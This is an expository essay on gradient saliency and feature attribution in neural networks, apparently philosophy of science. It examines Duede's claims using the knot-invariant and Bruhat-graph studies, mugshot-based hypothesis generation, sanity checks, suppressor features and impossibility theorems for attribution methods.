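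The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. In the real models, two of the worst misses were neurons whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

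To catch these, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model in the invented case has 30 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average to about 0.04. That is close to the true 0.05, though partly by luck, since the step is only meant to keep the component from being overlooked. Because of the extra backward passes, this correction takes more computation than the other one. It also helps less when researchers average over many pairs of texts, because effects that cancel on one pair usually don't cancel on the next.

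Kramár and colleagues missed fewer important components when they used both corrections, a combination they call AtP\*. In the example they show, most of the improvement for attention heads came from recalculating the attention weights. AtP\* was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated pieces of text than on the carefully matched pairs. However, they tested few pairs of texts because finding the exact effects for comparison takes a lot of computation. They also looked only at small components, and the straight-line estimate may be worse for an entire layer, where patching makes a bigger change.

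### Rechecking the estimates

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide the order in which to patch components exactly, starting with the highest estimate. If a component scored high by mistake, the exact test reveals the error after one extra run. A component that scored low by mistake is a bigger problem, since finding it for certain would mean patching everything.

They handle this by sampling. After setting aside the 1,024 components with the highest estimates, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and compare the effects of groups that contain a given component with those of groups that don't. They then calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component they missed, with 90%, 99% or 99.9% confidence. Testing more groups tightens the limit. The calculation depends on the effects of separate components roughly adding up, so it would be less trustworthy in a network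 where components often compensate for one another.

The same approach would work for DNA. Researchers could estimate the effect of every change from one gradient, then run the network on the altered sequences that look most important and on a random sample of the others. This is possible in both fields because researchers said in advance that the gradient should estimate the effect of a particular change on a particular trained network. Duede's phrase "computational expediency" fits this use of gradients well, because the exhaustive test defines the right answer and the gradient is a faster but less accurate way to approximate it.

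It fits the knot example less well, because Davies and colleagues didn't name an exact quantity that their scores were meant to approximate. They could have chosen the effect of shuffling a feature such as λ, which is activation patching applied to an input. Multiplying the derivative by the change in a knot's λ would estimate that effect. But neither the exact test nor the estimate could have replaced the retraining test, because both hold the original network fixed.

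## Readable and unreadable inputs

Duede's argument that saliency only saves computation starts from the inputs. The mathematicians already knew what every measurement of a knot meant, so ranking the measurements didn't clarify anything obscure. Whether this is true depends on what people need to know about a network besides the meaning of its features, not on whether a search could have produced the ranking.

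### What a feature means and whether the network uses it

A person can understand a feature without knowing whether a network's output depends on it. Suppose a bank trains a network to score loan applications, and one feature is the applicant's month of birth. Everyone at the bank understands that feature, but if a saliency ranking put it near the top, they would learn that the scores depend on it, and they would probably want to fix the network. Conversely, a biologist may find that a network's prediction depends on a certain stretch of DNA without knowing what that stretch does in a cell.

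Duede's remark that the inputs were transparent is about what the features mean. The mathematicians learned from the saliency scores how the trained network responded to those features, which nobody could have worked out from the definitions.

Duede could reply that a ranking still gives no meaning to any weight or hidden unit, but his account of opacity covers more than the meaning of parts. He holds that whether scientists may base a claim on a network depends partly on what the philosopher John Zerilli calls fathomability, the extent to which a person can immediately understand how a model relates its features to produce an output. A ranking doesn't make a network fathomable, but it gives partial information about how the network uses its features. For example, a bank that discovers its scores depend on birth months has learned something relevant to whether it should believe them.

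Duede comes close to saying this himself in a later paper, *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023). He distinguishes interpreting a model to understand how it reaches its outputs and how it would behave if the inputs changed (model-directed) from interpreting it to draw conclusions about the thing modelled (world-directed). For the taxi model, "the predicted fare rises by 3 euros per kilometre" is model-directed, and "taxi firms charge about 3 euros per kilometre" is world-directed. His example of a model-directed method is gradient saliency applied to an input layer. He adds that the results can give researchers initial evidence about which aspects of the world are relevant, but that they are local and don't show how the model relates inputs to outputs overall.

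The two papers are consistent if the first denies only that saliency gave meaning to the network's internal parts. But that limited denial doesn't answer the critic, who says the researchers had to learn something about the network's behaviour before they could state a conjecture, so Duede has to rely on his claim that a search could have done the same job.

### Which kind of transparency a ranking improves

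Because different algorithms can have the same input gradients, a ranking of features contributes little to any of Creel's three levels of transparency. At most, it helps rule out some algorithms. If the output never changes with a feature, whatever the values of the others, then the network has not learned an algorithm that makes real use of that feature. A low average score is weaker evidence, since the network may depend on the feature only in rare cases.

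A ranking mainly improves knowledge of the function the network computes, which is not one of Creel's levels. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) do have a category for this knowledge, functional interpretation, which concerns the whole relation between input and output. They distinguish it from mechanistic interpretation, which explains how the operations inside a model produce a solution. (Creel uses "functional transparency" to mean knowledge of the algorithm, so the two uses of "functional" conflict.) They also warn that a complex model's sensitivities offer only limited insight into how it works.

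### A graph with its labels removed

Duede discusses only the knot problem from the study by Davies and colleagues. The study's second problem is a harder test, because each input was easy to understand but the saliency results could not be interpreted on their own.

The problem concerns permutations, which are orderings of a list. In the permutation 1324, one pair of numbers is in the wrong order, since 3 comes before 2. In 3412, four pairs are. Now draw an arrow from one permutation to another whenever swapping two numbers leads from the first to the second and increases the number of pairs in the wrong order. The Bruhat interval between two permutations contains every permutation on some path of arrows from one to the other. The interval from 1324 to 3412 has ten permutations and 16 arrows:

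| Pairs in the wrong order | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1324 |
| 2 | 1342, 1423, 2314, 3124 |
| 3 | 1432, 2413, 3142, 3214 |
| 4 | 3412 |

Each such pair of permutations has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial in one variable, *q*. For 1324 and 3412 it is 1 + *q*, and for 123 and 321 it is 1. These polynomials matter in representation theory, which studies symmetries by turning them into matrices. In several important cases, the polynomials govern the structure of the representations that cannot be broken down further, which are the building blocks of the theory.

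Mathematicians already had algorithms for computing the polynomial from a labelled interval, which shows the permutation at each node. In the 1980s, Lusztig and Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which says that the labels are unnecessary because two intervals with the same shape always have the same polynomial. If it is true, ten unlabelled dots and 16 arrows are enough to determine 1 + *q*. Nobody knew a general method for computing the polynomial from the unlabelled graph, and the graphs with interesting polynomials are usually too large to study by eye.

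Davies and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled graph. Each node started with only two numbers, its counts of incoming and outgoing arrows. The network then passed numbers along the arrows in both directions for four rounds. To keep common, simple polynomials from dominating the data, the team kept one interval for each distinct polynomial among graphs with the same number of nodes. This left 24,322 graphs from the permutations of nine items.

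The network predicted the coefficients fairly well, which gave the team some confidence in the conjecture. Its accuracy depended on how they presented the graph, and it predicted much better from a smaller part of the interval that earlier mathematical work had suggested. So saliency was not their only clue about which parts of the graph mattered.

### Naming what the salient nodes had in common

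The team called a node *v* salient if the size of the loss gradient there, |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵥ|, was above the 99th percentile for the whole dataset.

These inputs are transparent by Duede's standard, since anyone can count the arrows at a node, but a reader can't make sense of the list of salient nodes. If salient nodes were spread in proportion to graph size, the largest graph, with 362,880 nodes, would have about 3,600 of them. It doesn't help a mathematician to learn that one of these has 17 arrows entering it and 19 leaving. The knot team averaged the score of λ over its dataset, but no one can do that for a particular node, because a node in one graph has no counterpart in another.

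The mathematicians made the list readable by restoring information they had withheld from the network. They sorted the arrows joining salient nodes by the swap each one represented. A *simple* swap exchanges two neighbouring items, such as 3 and 4. An *extremal* swap involves the first or last item. Of the 36 swaps of nine items, 8 are simple and 15 are extremal, with two in both groups.

They then retrained the network ten times and compared how often each kind of swap occurred among the salient nodes with how often it occurred in ten random samples of the same size.

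| Kind of swap | Frequency among salient nodes | *t* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Lower than in the samples | 25.7 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Extremal | Higher | −13.8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Other | Slightly higher | −3.2 | 0.01 |

Here *t* is the difference between the two averages divided by its statistical uncertainty, and a negative value means the swap was more common among the salient nodes. The effect appeared in predictions of the coefficients of *q*³ and *q*⁴, which mathematicians understand less well than the lower ones. It also appeared with cutoffs anywhere from the 95th to the 99.5th percentile.

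The tiny *P* values show that the pattern recurs when the network is retrained, but not that extremal swaps matter for the polynomial. The network might favour nodes in one region of the graph for some other reason, and extremal swaps might happen to be common there.

The network could not have responded to the swaps' names, because it never received them and nobody can recover them from the bare graph. For example, in the graph for permutations of 1, 2 and 3, replacing each permutation with its inverse, the permutation that undoes it, leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged. But it turns the arrow from 213 to 312, which swaps 2 and 3, into the arrow from 213 to 231, which swaps 1 and 3. The same arrow in the bare graph can therefore represent either a simple or a non-simple swap. The network must have responded to some pattern of arrows that often coincides with extremal swaps, and people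 described that pattern in terms of swaps.

They also chose to look at arrows instead of nodes, to sort the arrows by swap, and to group the swaps into these classes. Finding the result interesting took expertise too. Davies and colleagues write that the difference between simple and other swaps naturally matters, given how the polynomials are defined, but that it wasn't obvious why extremal swaps should be so common.

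### From extremal swaps to a formula

Thinking about the extremal swaps led the mathematicians to a way of splitting an interval into two parts. One part looks like an interval for permutations with one fewer item. The other is a hypercube, which generalises the square and the cube to any number of dimensions.

The interval from 1324 to 3412 is small enough to show both parts. The first part contains the permutations in which 4 is still in last place: 1324, 2314, 3124 and 3214. Deleting the 4 leaves 132, 231, 312 and 321, which form an interval for three items. The other part starts at 1324 and moves the 4 with a single swap. Within the interval, this leads to 1342 or 1423, and both have an arrow to 1432. These three permutations and 1324 form a square, which is a two-dimensional hypercube. Both swaps from 1324 involve the last item, so they are extremal.

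The team proved that every Bruhat interval can be split this way along its extremal swaps, and that the polynomial can be computed directly from the two parts. But the formula doesn't settle the conjecture. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2021), which gives the mathematical details, points out that finding the first part requires the labels. In the example, you have to know where the 4 is.

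The mathematicians noticed that an unlabelled graph can often be split into suitable parts in several ways, and that each way seemed to give the right polynomial. They conjectured that this always happens, which would remove the need for labels. They checked the conjecture by computer on all roughly 3 million intervals for permutations of up to seven items, and on a sample of more than 130,000 intervals for eight and nine items.

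This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that saliency interprets nothing when the inputs are transparent. The mathematicians understood the inputs and still learned something unexpected about what the network responded to. Duede could say that people did the interpreting and the derivatives only gave them material to work on. That seems right to me for the knots too, but he would then be conceding that an interpretive step took place. The network's algorithm remained as opaque as before, since the formula came from the mathematicians and nobody showed that the network computes anything like it.

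### Where the conjecture stands

Mathematicians have continued to use the hypercube idea. *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023) adapted it to prove the conjecture for one class of intervals. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) used it to state, without mentioning the polynomials, a property of graphs that would imply the conjecture for permutations. Zannoni (2026), in *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions*, calls the approach very promising and credits machine learning with a role in developing it.

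Another approach groups the paths through an interval into families called flipclasses. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups* (2025) used these to prove the conjecture for permutation intervals up to length 12 (Zannoni gives the limit as 10). An interval's length is the difference in the number of wrongly ordered pairs between its two ends. The full set of permutations of nine items is an interval of length 36, so the proof doesn't cover most of the large graphs.

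In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, and one of them contains a claimed proof of the whole conjecture. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) refers to the "eventual status of the claimed proof" and doesn't take a position on whether it is correct. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) also describes it as a claim, and says that a stronger conjecture about flipclasses remains unsettled. A correct proof of combinatorial invariance would not by itself establish the hypercube conjecture either, because the polynomial could depend only on the shape of the graph even if some ways of splitting the graph gave the wrong answer.

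### Pixels and faces

As with the graphs, everyone understands what a pixel's value in a photograph means, which is brightness, but it tells people almost nothing about what the photograph shows. A pixel at the same position may be part of an eye in one photograph and part of the background in the next, so averaging its saliency over a dataset doesn't help much.

People usually look at a map of all the scores for one image and name the region that stands out. If the map highlights an eagle's head, they may conclude that the network has learned to look for a white head. Duede uses this example to warn that such readings go well beyond the evidence. The same pixels could be highlighted if the network responded to the head's colour, its outline, or its contrast with the darker body.

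Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) faced this problem in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, a study of how judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Using arrest records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, they trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mugshot. The pixels alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to know what in the faces predicted those decisions.

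The researchers didn't rely on saliency maps, because a map shows where in a face the network is sensitive but not what it is sensitive to there. If the map highlights the area around the eyes, the network could be responding to the eyes' shape, tiredness, or an expression. A person looking at the map has to guess, and will probably guess something familiar.

Instead, they used a second network that generates realistic faces from a list of numbers. Small changes to these numbers alter the whole face while keeping it realistic. Starting from one face, they changed the numbers step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. This gave them pairs of similar faces with very different predictions. They showed many of these pairs to people and asked them to describe the differences.

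The most common answer was that one face looked better groomed. Ludwig and Mullainathan then generated pairs that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming, and people most often said that one face was heavier or fuller. Defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced were less likely to be jailed. When people rated real mugshots for these two traits, their ratings helped predict the judges' decisions, even after the researchers controlled for demographic characteristics and for facial traits that psychologists had already studied. These results support both traits as hypotheses about what influences judges, but they don't show whether judges react to grooming itself or to something that tends to accompany it.

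Their method still uses a gradient. If *z* is one of the numbers that control the generated face and *p* is the predicted chance of jail, the chain rule gives

∂*p*/∂*z* = Σ (∂*p*/∂pixelᵢ) · (∂pixelᵢ/∂*z*).

The first factor in each term is the derivative that a saliency map displays. The second factor converts changes in separate pixels into a change in the face. Nobody knows in advance what a single *z* means, so in Duede's sense these numbers are less transparent than pixels. The results were still easier to read, because people could look at the altered faces.

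The three cases differ in what people needed before they could read the result.

| Input | Meaning of one number | Same meaning in every example? | What people used to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knot measurement | A geometric quantity | Yes | The ranking and plots |
| Node in a Bruhat graph | Number of arrows | Yes, but nodes don't correspond across graphs | The names of the swaps |
| Pixel in a mugshot | Brightness | Yes, but it may show a different part of the face | Altered faces and viewers' descriptions |

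Duede's claim that the inputs were transparent is true in all three rows, but the ranking is readable only in the first, where each feature is also a quantity that experts reason with.

### Exploration and explanation

Zednik and Boelsen (2020) give methods like saliency a larger role in science than Duede does. In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that methods for explaining networks help scientists explore, and that this contribution is separate from the network's own. Exploration here includes finding a starting point for research, proposing a possible explanation, and checking whether a model suits its subject.

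Zednik and Boelsen's main example is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. It may predict diabetes because a patient is overweight, which they count as a good reason, or because the patient is old, which they count as a bad one. Doctors understand both features but can't tell from the prediction which one the network relied on. Zednik and Boelsen treat this ignorance as a kind of opacity, and say that methods for ranking inputs can reduce it. These rankings can be used to explain why a model gives an output because the inputs correspond to things in the world, such as a patient's weight. Explaining how the model works requires other methods.

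If this is right, Duede's first claim gets the importance of transparent inputs backwards. A ranking is informative because the features have familiar meanings, and it reduces one kind of opacity even though the features were never opaque. Zednik and Boelsen don't draw this conclusion about the knots. They wrote before the knot study appeared, and they discuss ranking methods other than gradient saliency. Their view also fits Duede's broader thesis, because a method can be valuable for exploration without justifying anything. Wetzel and colleagues similarly describe interpretation as part of scientific exploration and separate it from validation.

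I think Zednik and Boelsen go too far in saying that ranking inputs lets scientists identify the regularity a model has learned. The knot scores identified three quantities but not the ratio that connects them. Zednik and Boelsen are more careful about causes, saying that ranking inputs cannot show whether a regularity is causal and that even methods designed to find causes are insecure in science because the model may be false.

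Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets a higher standard by asking when a network helps people understand *why* something happens. On his account, they need an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and they must accept it, have grounds for accepting it, and be able to draw conclusions from it. An explanation must do more than predict successfully. It might state a law, describe a cause or mechanism, or show that many different phenomena follow the same pattern.

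He tests networks against this standard by writing a prediction as an argument. For the taxi model, one premise is that the ride was 1 kilometre with 4 minutes of waiting. Another is that fares depend on distance and waiting time in the way the model calculates. The conclusion is that the fare is 5 euros. With a deep network, scientists usually understand the premise about the input, but they can't break the premise about the function down into laws or causes, so they don't know whether the network contains an explanation.

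This separates two kinds of knowledge that Duede combines in his first claim. We can read the first premise because the inputs are transparent, while a saliency ranking gives information about the second. Beisbart also says that a network must use a variable that scientists consider explanatory to make its predictions, not merely contain it. He thinks that doctors who want to understand a diagnosis from Deep Patient should at least know which parts of the record were decisive. It seems to follow that a ranking of familiar inputs can be a small step towards explanation.

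Beisbart doesn't apply any of this to saliency in the knot study or criticise Duede. He cites Duede once, agreeing that the usefulness of networks for discovery is uncontroversial, and says that his own standard belongs to the context of justification. Duede could therefore accept Beisbart's whole account and say that the mathematicians never sought an explanation from the network.

One of Beisbart's examples resembles the work on Bruhat graphs. Researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets, then searched for a formula matching what it had learned and found Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's other laws. Some of the network's variables took the values of gravitational forces, and people recognised them as forces. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The mathematicians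 likewise recognised extremal swaps among the salient nodes because they already had names for the swaps. But they kept the names out of the network, so they could not have built the pattern into it that way.

His conditions suit thunderstorms and diseases better than theorems, which have no causes. But the requirement that people be able to state an explanation and draw conclusions from it makes sense in mathematics too. A list of three salient measurements doesn't meet it, because nobody can work out from the list how a knot's signature would change if λ doubled. The natural slope lets people work this out, because the slope would also double, and they would expect the signature to roughly double with it.

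## When the gradient points to the wrong features

Gradient saliency saves computation only if it identifies the features a slower method would have found. Researchers have looked for cases where it fails to do so since about 2017, mostly in image classifiers. Since nobody knows the correct saliency map for a photograph, they have usually tested for properties that any correct map should have.

Unlike most of these tests, the knot study had about a dozen features with fixed meanings and averaged the scores over a whole dataset. Several of the known failures depend on those differences.

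### Randomising the network

If a saliency map stays the same whatever a network has learned, it can't contain information about what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output back to the input, and computed a new map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

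Plain gradients passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation is a variant that makes the maps look cleaner by setting negative derivatives to zero as it works back through each ReLU. It failed the first test because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps did change after the labels were shuffled, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

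Adebayo and colleagues found mixed results for integrated gradients and gradient times input. In one example, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed score stopped resembling the original almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by something close to the pixel values, so even a random gradient leaves a trace of the picture. An edge detector produces similar-looking maps without using a network. A person who sees a bird's outline may nevertheless conclude that the network recognised the bird.

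Later critics accept the principle but doubt that the test can rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so similar maps from the two networks could both be right. They designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed.

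*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that the randomization test favors noisy maps. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would get an excellent score, because its maps would never resemble each other. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test. Binder and colleagues also blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients.

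They add that randomising a layer may not change a network much, because some networks have connections that bypass the layer. The outputs before and after randomisation then remain correlated, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on the map. Recent work mostly treats the test this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such tests necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the weight test as one diagnostic among others.

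The knot scores would almost certainly pass. Random weights aren't biased towards λ or any other feature, so averaging the scores from ten untrained networks should give every feature roughly the same score. The three high scores must therefore have come from training, although that doesn't make them correct.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, changed what networks learn in a more realistic way. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the answer. In another, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. The third had no watermarks.

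The first group of networks used the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. A good saliency method should therefore give the watermark more importance in these networks than in the second group.

Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients but not plain gradients. All five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of which photographs the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in the scores, while whether the watermark had been a clue or irrelevant in training explained at most 3%. For some methods, representing dark pixels with high numbers and bright ones with low numbers reversed the effect, and the watermarked area received less importance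 than the same area without a watermark.

They conclude that the scores mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the image. The evidence for these five methods is strong, but the experiments used only one type of network and discarded the signs of the scores, which hid real changes in the earlier tests. Extending the result to plain gradients would require a further test, because plain gradients aren't multiplied by the pixel value. A table of knot invariants contains nothing conspicuous in the way a watermark is, but a feature with unusually large values could have a similar effect on the scores from a method that multiplies by the input.

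### Moving the zero point

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the scores depend on which value is recorded as zero. If the taxi company starts recording waiting time as minutes above or below five, and the model adds 2.5 euros to compensate, every predicted fare stays the same. But for a wait of 4 minutes, gradient times input changes from 2 to −0.5.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* applies the same adjustment to images, changing the constants in the first layer to cancel whatever is added to the pixels. After a uniform shift in brightness, integrated gradients gave the same map if its baseline was the darkest possible image, but a different one if the baseline was zero. After a checkerboard-shaped shift, none of the baselines tried kept the map the same. The checkerboard appeared in the maps, even though the network classified the digits as before. SmoothGrad fails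 whenever the method it averages fails.

The team subtracted each feature's mean before training on the knots, so gradient times input would have given λ a score of zero for any knot with an average λ. Plain gradients don't have this problem.

### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

None of these tests shows whether the highest-ranked features help to predict the answer. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient, then made one dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, and another that kept the same number from the bottom. They trained a new network on each dataset. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

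Shah and colleagues found that, for a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, the pixels ranked highest by gradient gave higher accuracy than those ranked lowest. For a similar network trained on pictures of clothing, the ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For larger networks trained on two sets of photographs of objects, the lowest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy when less than 40% of the pixels were kept. Shah and colleagues report that the findings also hold for gradients of the loss, the kind the knot team used. Gradients were much more informative in networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

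The test keeps different pixels in each image, so the shape of the blanked-out region can itself hint at the label, and the new network can learn from that hint. To avoid this weakness, Shah and colleagues also made images in which they knew where the information was. Each image had two blocks, one above the other. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the label, and the other contained a meaningless square pattern. The digit was at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

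Networks classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted the digit and largely ignored the pattern. Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for when a map of one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. A network that has to find a digit in either position must be sensitive to both, so the gradient may describe the network correctly and still mislead someone who wants to know which block the network relied on for this image.

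They also proved a simplified version for an extremely wide network with one hidden layer. Suppose there are ten inputs, and the label appears in one of the first five, chosen at random for each example. The gradient can then be equally large for the first five and zero for the rest, so it fails to identify which input carried the label in a given example. But an average over the dataset would correctly rank the five useful inputs as tied for first.

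The knot scores are averages of this kind, so feature leakage is a much smaller problem for them than for a saliency map of one photograph or a list of salient nodes in a Bruhat graph.

### Features that cancel noise

A network may need a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a model predicts the weight of honey in a jar from the jar's weight when full, *x*₁, and when empty, *x*₂. The honey weighs *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the derivatives are 1 and −1, and gradient saliency ranks the two features equally. But if producers choose jars without regard to the amount of honey, the weight of the empty jar by itself carries no information about the weight of the honey.

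Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it removes unwanted variation from another feature. If the weight of the honey has a standard deviation of 100 grams and the weight of the empty jars has one of 300 grams, the weight of the full jars has a standard deviation of √(100² + 300²), or about 316 grams.

| Features in the model | Share of the variation in honey explained |
|---|---|
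| Empty jar | 0% |
| Full jar | 10% |
| Both | 100% |

Rescaling the features doesn't help much. Measured per standard deviation, the derivatives are 316 for the full jar and −300 for the empty one.

Clark and colleagues credit Haufe and colleagues (2014), among others, with pointing out that the best possible model must use suppressors. They credit Wilming and colleagues (2022) with proposing that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that standard, the gradient wrongly marks the empty jar as important, though it correctly measures the model's sensitivity, since adding 10 grams to *x*₂ alone lowers the prediction by 10 grams.

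For linear models there is a remedy, which *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* describes as part of a method called PatternAttribution. It uses the covariance of each feature with the output, which measures how far the two vary together:

*a*ᵢ = cov(*x*ᵢ, *y*) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ cov(*x*ⱼ, *y*).

For the jars, the covariances are 10,000 and 0, so the scores are 1 for the full jar and 0 for the empty one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to other models by applying a similar correction to a linear approximation around one input. On a benchmark with known answers, this method produced fewer false positives than the methods it was compared with.

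Whether to apply such a correction depends on the purpose. A doctor looking for signs of a disease could be misled by a feature that only corrects for differences between scanners. Someone looking for a formula needs the suppressor, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ can't be calculated without it. The imaginary part of μ is a partial example, since it predicts little by itself but is needed to calculate the natural slope. Clark and colleagues say that suppressors severely limit how useful these methods are for scientific discovery. That seems right when the goal is to find causes, but not in the knot example.

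Like forward selection, the association standard also has trouble with features that work only in combination, because checking them one at a time would reject them all.

### Directions that the data never take

When two features are always equal, training a linear model leaves the difference between their weights at its random starting value. More generally, training doesn't change any part of a linear model's weights that has no effect on its outputs for the training examples, but that part still affects the derivatives of the output with respect to the features. The noise in DNA gradients from raising all four letters together arises in a similar way.

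The knots give an exact example because the cusp volume *V* equals λ*b*/2 for every knot. Suppose a network had learned the natural slope perfectly, and someone added the term *k*(*V* − λ*b*/2) to its output. The term is zero for every knot, so the predictions stay the same, even for knots held back from training, but the derivatives change. The derivatives for the invented knot with λ = 10, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 are as follows.

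| *k* | λ | *a* | *b* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −6.6 | 1 |
| −0.32 | 0.52 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.32 |

Setting *k* = 1 makes *b* dominate the ranking, and setting *k* = −0.32 removes *b* from it, but no test on real knots could distinguish the three functions.

A lender could use this freedom to hide its use of a feature from an auditor by adding a term that is close to zero for all real applicants but changes the gradients. Clark and colleagues list deliberate manipulation among the known weaknesses of attribution methods, citing a 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues. An auditor should therefore be cautious when they have only a saliency ranking from a model that someone else controls.

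The knot team trained their own network, so any misleading gradients would have been accidental. A dozen features have few such exact relations among them, and geometers know many of these. Photographs have far more approximate relations, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Repeating the training ten times also helped, but it couldn't reveal a tendency that all ten networks shared, such as using *b* rather than *V*.

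*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, describes a general limit on ranking strongly related features. When two equally good networks disagree about which of two such features matters more, a single ranking for both networks must either be wrong about one of them or leave the features tied. Averaging over ten runs gives a stable ranking of what such networks tend to respond to, but that ranking may be wrong for any particular network.

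### An impossibility theorem that leaves out plain gradients

Some attribution methods avoid the problem of flat regions by comparing an input with a distant baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this limits what their scores can show. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
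- Linearity, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the same economic theory as the order-averaging method described earlier, have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete because derivatives don't have to add up to any particular value.

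The theorem concerns whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the output behaves when one feature changes by up to some amount δ, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline is more than δ away. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine a given behaviour near the input with many different piecewise-linear shapes elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

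An example with one feature shows why. Let *f*(*x*) = *x*/2. Let *g* rise from 0 to 2 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then fall by 1 for every further unit of *x*. At *x* = 2 both functions equal 1, and at a baseline of 0 both equal 0, so any complete method gives *x* a score of 1 in both cases. But raising *x* slightly from 2 increases *f* and decreases *g*, as the gradients, 0.5 and −1, correctly show.

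The guarantee concerns the worst case among all models of a given type, so integrated gradients may still work well for many real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in the average case, both in theory for a family of polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets. They don't present plain gradients as a general solution, since a gradient can mispredict the effect of any change that isn't tiny. Once the question is precise, they recommend evaluating the model many times at the inputs of interest. This is similar to the search Duede suggests, and here it is slower but gives a better answer.

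The theorem has little bearing on the knot study. The team used plain gradients and discarded the signs, so they weren't trying to learn from the scores whether raising λ would raise or lower the signature. They learned that from plots.

### Which of these errors would retraining reveal?

The knot team retrained the network on the three chosen features, and its accuracy stayed at 78%. The table shows which ranking mistakes this kind of test could have exposed.

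| Possible mistake | Would retraining on the chosen features reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The chosen features are irrelevant | Yes, accuracy would fall to about 25% |
| The ranking missed a useful feature | Yes, if the feature affects average accuracy |
| One of the chosen features is unnecessary | Only if the team also retrained without it |
| One of the chosen features is a suppressor | No, since the new network needs it too |
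| Another set of features would do as well | No |

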